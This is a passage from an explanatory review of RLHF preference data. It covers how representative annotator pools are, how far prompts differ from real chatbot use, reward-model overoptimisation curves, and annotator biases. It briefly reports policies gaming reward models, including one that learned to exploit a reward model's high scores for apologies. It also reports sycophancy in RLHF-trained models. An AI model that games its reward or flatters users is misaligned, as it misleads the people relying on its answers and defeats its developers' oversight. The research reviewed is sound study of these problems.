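These jumps are weaker evidence of cultural difference than they look. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, support was spread fairly evenly over the ten leading models, so chance alone can change which model comes first. A small regional sample would show some change in ranking even if its members had the same tastes as everyone else. Conversation topic also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

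In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people choose for others. They treated the model a panel had rated highest on average as its choice, then looked at how a wider population had rated that model. In the US, panels of 100 men chose models that served the whole sample worse than those chosen by panels of 100 people from the full sample. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for non-White participants.

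Small panels also did worse than large ones, even when drawn from the representative sample. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model in the US was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. These experiments used ratings to choose among finished models, so they don't show how much the same ratings would change a model in training.

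### Do groups differ in what they call unsafe?

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of safety ratings for each conversation. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced pool of raters, 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age and ethnic group, and later excluded 19 raters for careless work.

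Some groups of raters agreed among themselves more than others did, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters most often chose their group's most common answer. The second measure does not correct for chance, so a group can score high on it just by using one label very often. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic characteristics influenced safety ratings more than others.

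Only 104 people gave the 36,400 ratings, including 25 White and 13 multiracial raters, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of ratings.

### Preferences that the responses cannot reveal

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can only choose among the responses it is shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, the dataset can't record that some people would prefer a religious one.

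To test how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses. The researchers hand-picked three, one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one between them. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

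In every country, people's choices varied widely but centred on the balanced answers. Almost all the English answers from 21 leading models fell towards the secular and individualist ends. Only 41% of participants had average scores within the models' range. The analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, which may exaggerate the gap.

This narrow range of responses can keep models from learning a preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label each pair of responses according to a single value, such as always choosing the more traditional one, to imitate annotators who all want the same thing. After fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses, models expressed the chosen value hardly more than before, with win rates near 50% against their versions before fine-tuning. The researchers then had one model write four responses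 at once, instructing it to represent diverse values. Fine-tuning on those raised the win rates to about 70–90%. The exact figures may be inflated because GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final scores, though it did this in both conditions.

They used the second method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. By their count, Anthropic HH had 115 annotators and was entirely in English, and PRISM's comparisons are 99% English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

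### Does a different pool train a different model?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. In it, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An uncensored model had written the responses, some of them with instructions to, for example, answer as a believer in patriarchy.

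Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models on ratings from one group at a time. Each comparison between two groups used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and the table gives the average effect across the seven models.

| Groups | Difference in their ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated responses 18% less toxic | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
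| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated responses 27% more emotionally aware | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated responses 44% more emotionally aware | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the size of the rating. The effects on the models are real but small, at 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

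The groups who saw more emotional awareness in the responses produced models with less of it. This is probably because generous raters approve of mediocre responses, so training on their ratings changes the model less. The result also depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness. These matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but Black users might not find the model trained on Black participants' ratings any less aware.

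The effect appeared in all seven models, so it doesn't depend on one particular model. But all seven learned from the same people's ratings, and a new sample of men and women might not produce it again. Training models on ratings from random halves of the participants would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote. That gap is more than twice the gender effect. Averaging the ratings leaves one label per response, as a majority vote does, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229, so the advantage of keeping every rating over a majority vote isn't mainly due to having more data.

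### Separating the pool from pretraining

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, isolated the effect of the opinions in the data. They started from survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagreed, including 200 that divided the groups by party. From these they built eleven training sets, with the share of examples giving the first group's answer rising from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They trained the same three base models on each set to hold pretraining constant.

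The mix strongly affected the models' answers. When the models answered directly, their answers agreed with the better-represented group even more often than the training data did. When they reasoned first, their answers roughly matched the mix. On questions the training had not covered, their answers shifted in the same direction but by less.

A real annotator pool would produce a much weaker signal than the experiment's data, because Liu and colleagues used only each group's majority answer. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose the "Democratic" answer to some question. A pool with 70% Democrats would then give that answer 54% of the time, whereas in the experiment a 70% Democratic share means that exactly 70% of the examples contain it.

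The study also gives reason to doubt that balanced data produces a balanced model. Liu and colleagues first gave a model a political leaning by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced data removed the leaning, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place, and strongly partisan models returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the other side. If leanings from pretraining are as hard to remove, a representative pool may not be enough to correct them. But Liu and colleagues created the leanings they tested, so the experiment doesn't measure the strength of those from pretraining.

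Xu and colleagues believe that pretraining text probably influences a model's values more than later training data does. In the Community Alignment study, some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, which fits that view. Annotators' preferences can't easily explain this difference unless the developers used different annotators for each language.

### Do demographics explain enough to matter?

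People of the same age, sex or politics often disagree, so demographics may be a poor guide to what any one person prefers. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.33 to 0.44 within each group. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the context was the same. Chua and colleagues also warn against treating "Malaysian users" as a group with one preference.

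This is a good argument against guessing an individual's taste from a census category, but a weaker one against balancing the pool, because differences shared by a group remain in the average of a large dataset after individual differences cancel out. If two groups of equal size have average ratings that differ by 0.2 standard deviations, group membership explains about 1% of the variation in ratings. Yet if a developer recruits 10,000 people from only one group, their average rating will differ from the combined average of both groups by 0.1 standard deviations, ten times the random error.

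An error of that size changes the winner only when two responses are nearly tied, but training can magnify it. Suppose 48% of users prefer response A, but 52% of a skewed pool do. With the same settings that turned a 60–40 split into 98–2, the policy would give A 69% of the time instead of 31%, so a four-point difference in the votes becomes a 38-point difference in the policy's behaviour.

### Whose choices do the guidelines record?

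Annotators' labels depend on their instructions as well as their own preferences. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same people would have favoured different responses in each. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the model partly reflected their own preferences, and through them the company's.

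Screening has a similar effect, because an annotator who keeps disagreeing with the researchers may never be hired. Chalkidis concludes that annotators keep substantial discretion but that guidelines and training heavily bias how they use it. If a developer recruits a more diverse pool of annotators but keeps the old guidelines and screening test, the labels may reflect little of the added diversity.

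In DICES, Google's in-house safety experts, who define the guidelines for raters, disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% the experts' label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. DICES deliberately uses difficult conversations, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Still, with the same raters, a guideline that made the crowd follow the experts would have changed about a third of these labels.

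The objection is strong for InstructGPT and for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had detailed rules. It is weaker for Anthropic HH, where workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, and weakest for PRISM, which had no guidelines about good responses. It also can't explain the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because all their participants read the same definitions. Annotators probably follow guidelines on the points they cover and their own tastes on the rest, such as how warm an answer should sound.

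The datasets therefore also record the preferences of the people who write the rules. Chalkidis describes a 2024 experiment that compared a model trained on Anthropic's own principles with one trained on principles from about 1,000 US adults. The second model showed less social bias and was more responsive on contentious topics. Most developers have not adopted anything similar.

### Representative of whom?

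A sample can only represent a particular population, and Xu and colleagues advise developers to define that population before recruiting, as survey researchers do. Ziems and colleagues distinguish the people who use a language model from those it affects indirectly. When a doctor uses one to write clinical notes, for example, its mistakes may harm a patient who never uses it.

Current users are the obvious people to ask about tone, length and format, since they have to read the answers. But they don't include people whom the product has already put off or who don't speak its main languages. A sample matched to the census includes those people, although it also counts the preferences of people who may never use a chatbot.

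When a request could harm others, the population has to include everyone affected, because users who want help harassing a neighbour shouldn't decide whether the chatbot provides it. For questions of fact, a developer should ask experts, because a representative sample of the public would reproduce common misconceptions. But expertise doesn't settle questions of value, as the three psychiatrists' disagreement about empathy showed. A dataset that mixes these comparisons probably needs several pools of annotators, each deciding different questions.

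A sample also needs more than equal quotas to match its population. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call their 15,000-person survey "representative" because they matched it on age, gender, education and region, with race added in the US. They call parts of the Community Alignment dataset "balanced" instead, because they matched those parts only on age, gender and ethnicity.

If a developer knows who the annotators are, weighting can correct some of the remaining imbalance. In the example with younger and older people, the pool was 70% younger and the users were 20% younger. Each younger annotator's label should therefore count 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29 times, and each older annotator's 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67 times. This restores the right proportions but makes the result less precise. The standard formula for the effective number of annotators is

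$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of annotator $i$. For 100 annotators it gives about 46. Weighting also can't recover the views of people who are missing from the pool altogether, so someone has to recruit them.

Asking a wider range of people need not be expensive. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to roughly £16,000 for all 1,500, excluding Prolific's fees and the researchers' time. Cost is a poor excuse for a large AI company, at least when the questions need no special expertise.

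## Do the prompts and responses resemble real use?

Even if a developer's annotators match its users, the developer still has to choose which prompts and responses they judge. A prompt mismatch occurs when the prompts in the dataset differ from what users ask, and a response mismatch occurs when the responses differ from those the trained model will write. The two have to be fixed separately, because a dataset with realistic prompts can still have outdated responses, and vice versa.

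### What do people ask chatbots?

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They compared these with three other collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post, and Open Assistant contains prompts that volunteers wrote for the project.

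| Collection | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | Tokens per response | Turns in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2.54 | 296 | 441 | 53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.02 | 70 | 216 | 78% |
| ShareGPT | 3.51 | 94 | 348 | 92% |
| Open Assistant | 2.34 | 33 | 212 | 56% |

The typical WildChat message is probably much shorter than the mean of 296 tokens. The standard deviation is 1,609, more than five times the mean, so a few very long messages must be raising the average.

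WildChat's users aren't typical either, since free and anonymous access appeals to some people more than others. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, compared with 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.5% in Open Assistant. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that more than half of 15,000 WildChat interactions labelled German open with the same request for ten keywords, which suggests a script or a shared template.

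The best evidence on ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had language models classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. The sample leaves out business accounts, users under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of training.

In Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, nearly 80% of messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% concerned programming. An earlier study of Claude, which they cite, put programming at 33% of work-related conversations, so the right mix of prompts depends on the product. A classifier put 62% of WildChat's English conversations under "assisting or creative writing", while writing made up about a quarter of ChatGPT use by the end of Chatterji and colleagues'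 study. The categories don't match exactly, but they would have to differ a great deal to explain that gap.

Real use also changes quickly, so a dataset that matched ChatGPT's traffic in 2024 would have been out of date in 2025. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, writing fell from 36% to 24% over the study period, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%.

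### How far are the datasets from this?

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that UltraFeedback's questions all come from existing datasets and are all single-turn. Some are from ShareGPT, so UltraFeedback contains requests from real users, but without the rest of the conversation.

Shi and colleagues report a mean prompt length of 159 tokens for UltraFeedback, 186 for Anthropic HH and 929 for WildFeedback, which they built from WildChat. The sixfold gap between UltraFeedback and WildFeedback exaggerates the difference in what people type, because a WildFeedback prompt includes the whole conversation up to the response in question. Two average WildChat user messages and one average response total 1,033 tokens. The average WildChat user message is less than twice as long as the average UltraFeedback prompt.

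The same comparison lists HelpSteer2's prompts at an average of 713 tokens and its responses at 1,492, more than three times the average response in WildChat. Both HelpSteer2 figures are probably character counts, in which case its prompts average about 180 tokens, much like those in the other datasets.

The missing turns are a bigger problem than the missing tokens, because a model can't learn from single-turn comparisons to accept a correction or to keep following an instruction from three messages earlier. About 41% of WildChat conversations continue after the first response. Anthropic HH covers later turns because it has comparisons at every turn.

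Editing requests are probably underrepresented too. About two thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT study asked for changes to text the user supplied, such as a translation or a critique. UltraFeedback's prompts average 159 tokens, or about 120 words, which leaves little room for a draft report.

Newer logs contain longer conversations. *ShareChat* (2025) collected 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from five chatbot platforms, with an average of 4.62 turns per conversation. Users had made these conversations public, and they probably share their longer and more interesting ones, so the average across all conversations may be lower.

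None of these figures covers agentic work well. A coding agent may edit files and run tests dozens of times before anyone can judge the result, but WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M record only exchanges of text. An annotator comparing two such runs would have to inspect both sets of changes, which takes far longer than reading two chat answers. This is part of the reason laboratories now buy whole tasks with tests or rubrics attached, as Mercor's Brendan Foody described. One study collected human comparisons of plans for undoing a computer agent's damage, but those plans are much shorter than full runs.

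Unusual prompts do no harm if people would judge responses to ordinary prompts the same way. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They trained copies of a small Llama model on the opening prompts of different collections and measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any copy except the one trained on the collection being predicted. So real users ask most of what the curated collections contain, and the risk is in what those collections leave out. The test covers only the wording of prompts, though, not how well a model answers them.

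### Voting sites

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, gives developers preference data from people who fall somewhere between hired annotators and ordinary users. Unpaid visitors type any question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They know what they meant by their own questions, which a hired annotator often has to guess.

But many visitors come to test the models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the site's conversations as shorter than WildChat's (70 tokens per message against 296), with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. *Search Arena* (2025), which gathered votes on chatbots that search the web, reports a larger gap, with an average prompt length of 57 against 595 for WildChat. Search questions tend to be short anyway, so only part of that gap comes from the voting format.

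Someone who asks a riddle to trick a model doesn't need the answer. They can judge whether it is right, but their vote is weak evidence of whether they would find a longer explanation useful at work. Votes should therefore be most reliable for facts and puzzles, and less reliable for advice that people have to act on before they know whether it is good. The sites also attract people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and they have no quotas to correct for this.

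### Why does a reward model fail on new responses?

Even with realistic prompts, a reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, and training the policy then changes the responses it writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training responses and on the optimised policy's responses.

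Suppose every labelled answer about the wool jumper has between 50 and 150 words, and people prefer the longer ones because they mention the detergent. A reward model that adds one point for every 50 words will rank these pairs correctly. Training the policy to maximise this reward then leads it to write 600-word answers. These score nine points more than a 150-word answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 99.99% of people would prefer them. People may stop preferring longer answers at 200 words, but no labelled pair contained an answer that long.

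Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, because the most overrated responses get the highest scores, along with the best ones. An error that affects one response in a thousand at the start of training can affect most responses by the end.

Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's responses doesn't necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this for a reward model that can only approximate people's preferences. Even with unlimited comparisons, the model learns the best approximation for the starting policy's responses, which generally differs from the best approximation for the later policy's responses. Training may therefore never reach the best policy. In principle, a reward model that could represent preferences exactly would avoid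 this problem, but no one has such a model.

### The overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

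The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ mostly reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and falls to zero at 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted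 the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before it got worse. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas repeating the same comparisons four times didn't improve them. In these experiments, a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early and didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance.

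The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels would help. If a developer splits the same total distance into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on new responses before each stage, the final score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Four stages would add about $1.4\beta d$, and sixteen would add twice that. Gao and colleagues derived this result from the curves but didn't test it.

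The gold model's labels contained no misclicks or bias towards a friendly tone, so the experiment measures only the error from imitating a judge imperfectly. Human mistakes would add to that error. The policies were also tiny by current standards. The two sizes compared, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, overoptimised by about the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, but the range is narrow.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4.

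### What have later experiments added?

Ackermann and colleagues tried to repair the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy would still be likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair's ideal weight is three times two, or six. They used a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge.

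On Reddit summaries, a small Pythia model beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time with the paper's method. The gain was 9 points for a Qwen model and 28 for a larger Pythia model, for which ordinary reinforcement learning had gone badly. On short chatbot answers, the gain was 3 to 4 points.

These gains don't measure the damage from response mismatch, because the method also changed the KL penalty to tie the policy to its most recent version instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighted reward model therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement. To keep training stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007 and makes the correction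 they tested much weaker than the one in their proof.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy then exploited. This is only one case, but it shows that the fault persists in recent work and that policies can exploit features no developer would think to check. The researchers found that the policy's internal activations differed clearly between exploitative and normal responses, so they feed those activations to the reward model during training to address the problem.

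### Should the model write its own training pairs?

The obvious way to fix response mismatch is to have annotators compare on-policy responses, which are written by the model being trained. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either the original responses or the model's own. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled every pair, so only the responses differed. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after one and two rounds of training.

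| Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Original | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Original, then original | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Original, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

By the second round, the original responses were nearly useless for Llama, while its own responses kept helping. Zephyr did better with the original responses at first and with its own afterwards. Phi-2 hardly changed, and its differences of a point or two could easily be chance with 805 test questions.

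Sun and colleagues explain this by two stages of training, in which a model needs varied examples until it has learned what people like, and high-quality ones after that. This is plausible, since Llama had already been through Meta's full training, whereas this version of Zephyr had only been trained to imitate example answers. When a weak model generates both responses in a pair, both may be poor, and learning which is better doesn't teach it what a good response looks like.

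The strength of the model that writes the responses also seems to matter. Shi and colleagues also trained three models on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either new GPT-4 responses or each model's own, with GPT-4 choosing the winners. All three models had higher length-adjusted win rates with the GPT-4 responses, for example 32.2% against 28.8% for Llama 3. The models imitated the preferred responses before the DPO stage, which gives an advantage to text from a stronger model. Still, the result suggests that using old, weak responses is a bigger problem than using another model's responses.

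### Old prompts with new responses

According to Shi and colleagues, developers commonly keep UltraFeedback's prompts but generate new responses, because the original ones come from outdated models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates new responses to prompts from UltraFeedback and two larger collections, Skywork and Tulu 3, and reports substantial improvements over all three original datasets.

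The choice of responses still needs testing for each model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the source of the responses as a setting to tune. In several cases, DPO did better with two responses picked at random from the model's six than with the best and the worst, although most developers expect the opposite.

Regenerating responses reduces the mismatch only at the start of training, because the new pairs come from the model as it was before training. The developer has to repeat the process as the model changes, and every new pair needs a new label, usually from an LLM.

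Regenerating a dataset's responses does not update its prompts. A developer who regenerates the responses in UltraFeedback in 2026 gets up-to-date answers to single-turn questions that other people had assembled by 2023. The dataset would still lack multi-turn conversations, such as one in which a user pastes in a contract, asks for changes and then complains about the third paragraph.

### How far does the training generalise?

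Defenders of existing datasets can reply that a model doesn't need an example of every request, because one that learns to answer short questions accurately and clearly should do the same with long ones. The Llama and Zephyr results support a modest version of this claim, since both models improved on AlpacaEval questions after training on questions from UltraFeedback.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on mostly new prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from WildChat users. The best reward model averaged 84%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four responses. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the older RewardBench, but the harder format could explain most of the drop, because the older test offered only two responses. A model that beats any one wrong response 90% of the time would beat three independent ones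 only 73% of the time. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that reward models do worse on new prompts.

Choosing the right response in a test is easier than guiding a policy through training. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. For comparison, they had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the model before training, on a different mix of tasks. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

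| Reward model built from | Preference data | Score after reinforcement learning | Score from picking the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The reward models built from Llama were the best at picking among finished responses and the worst when used for training. They were trained on the same labels as the other reward models, so the preference data can't explain the difference. They may have scored the starting policy's responses accurately but become unreliable as training changed the policy. Malik and colleagues didn't measure the reward models' accuracy during training, so this remains a guess.

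A test built on votes from Chatbot Arena did not predict the failure. One reward model built from Tulu and one built from Llama both scored 63.5% on it, yet the policies trained with them reached 59.5 and 56.4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced that test, had found a similar problem with the original RewardBench, where higher scores among top reward models correlated with worse results after RLHF.

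The last row of the table comes closest to testing prompt mismatch. Malik and colleagues used Tulu's prompts for the reinforcement learning, and reward models trained only on Skywork's data produced roughly half to three quarters of the usual gain. They attribute the smaller gain to the unfamiliar prompts. But Skywork's dataset is also less than a third the size of Tulu's and has different responses and labels, and Tulu's includes responses from the model they were training, so the cause could instead be a response mismatch. A clean experiment would have the same models answer two sets of prompts, one curated and one from real users, and the same annotators label both sets of responses.

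Developers can test their own reward models without waiting for that experiment. They could take 400 recent conversations from consenting users, have the current policy write two responses to each, and ask annotators which is better. At Google's 2023 price, the labels would cost about $270. The reward model's accuracy on these 400 comparisons would have a standard error of a little over two percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 75% on held-out pairs to 65% on real ones. Long conversations would cost more to label, but leaving them out would reintroduce the mismatch between test prompts and real use.

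## What sways human and LLM annotators besides quality?

Even on realistic conversations, annotators often respond to features of a response that have little to do with its quality. Collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes, but it makes the majority label more likely to reflect an error that most annotators share. Suppose the worse of two responses sounds more confident, and 60% of annotators prefer it for that reason. A majority vote would pick the worse response 65% of the time with three annotators, 73% with nine, and about 98% with 101.

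Training can create a bias even when annotators judge well, because a label records which response won but not why. Suppose the answer that warns against washing the wool jumper in hot water is also a bulleted list, and it wins. The label fits a preference for sound advice and a preference for bullet points equally well. Only other comparisons, with bulleted bad advice or good advice in plain prose, can distinguish the two. Without them, a reward model may learn to favour bullet points, which are probably easier for it to detect than sound laundry advice.

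A preference for a surface feature is not always a mistake. Some people find lists easier to read, and a developer may want to respect that taste. But someone who prefers a response because its confident tone led them to believe a false statement would probably choose differently after checking the statement.

### Confidence hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects people's ability to spot errors. The researchers told language models to answer either cautiously or assertively and hid these instructions from the annotators. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

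Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer in the cautious responses, which were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the quality ratings, since good answers may sound more assured. But a separate test shows that a general impression can affect judgments of fact. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses paired with the wrong prompts. The crowdworkers correctly called these responses irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

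Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got the same quality ratings. This is consistent with RLHF rewarding confidence, but it is only one model. Also, two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose own model they found to be the least assertive for its quality.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues compared responses that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written responses that agreed with it. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred the responses that agreed. When the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 selected the best of many responses, the selected answers were more sycophantic than those selected by a reward model adjusted to discourage sycophancy.

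These results supported the popular explanation that chatbots flatter users because human annotators like and reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this at Meta on three datasets of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user on a seven-step scale and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In the table, the gap is the second column minus the fourth, and the last column excludes ties.

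| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Gap | More agreeable response won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both Anthropic HH and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

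Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the idea that annotators generally prefer flattery. That is fair for the two datasets with paid annotators. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because those voters had typed the claims themselves, and people may mind being corrected more when the belief is their own. But the datasets also differ in topics and responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of judging one's own claim.

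If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will usually be justified in preferring responses that agree with the user, but a reward model trained on those preferences may learn to reward agreement in general.

### Five features, tested on people and models

In real pairs, features occur together, so a long answer may win because it contains more information, not because it is long. To separate such features, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

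The study tested the effects of length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. The study also tested four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The reward models preferred the structured response in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People chose structured responses about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Either lists made the answers easier to read, or people and models share the same bias. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody measured how well each version served its readers.

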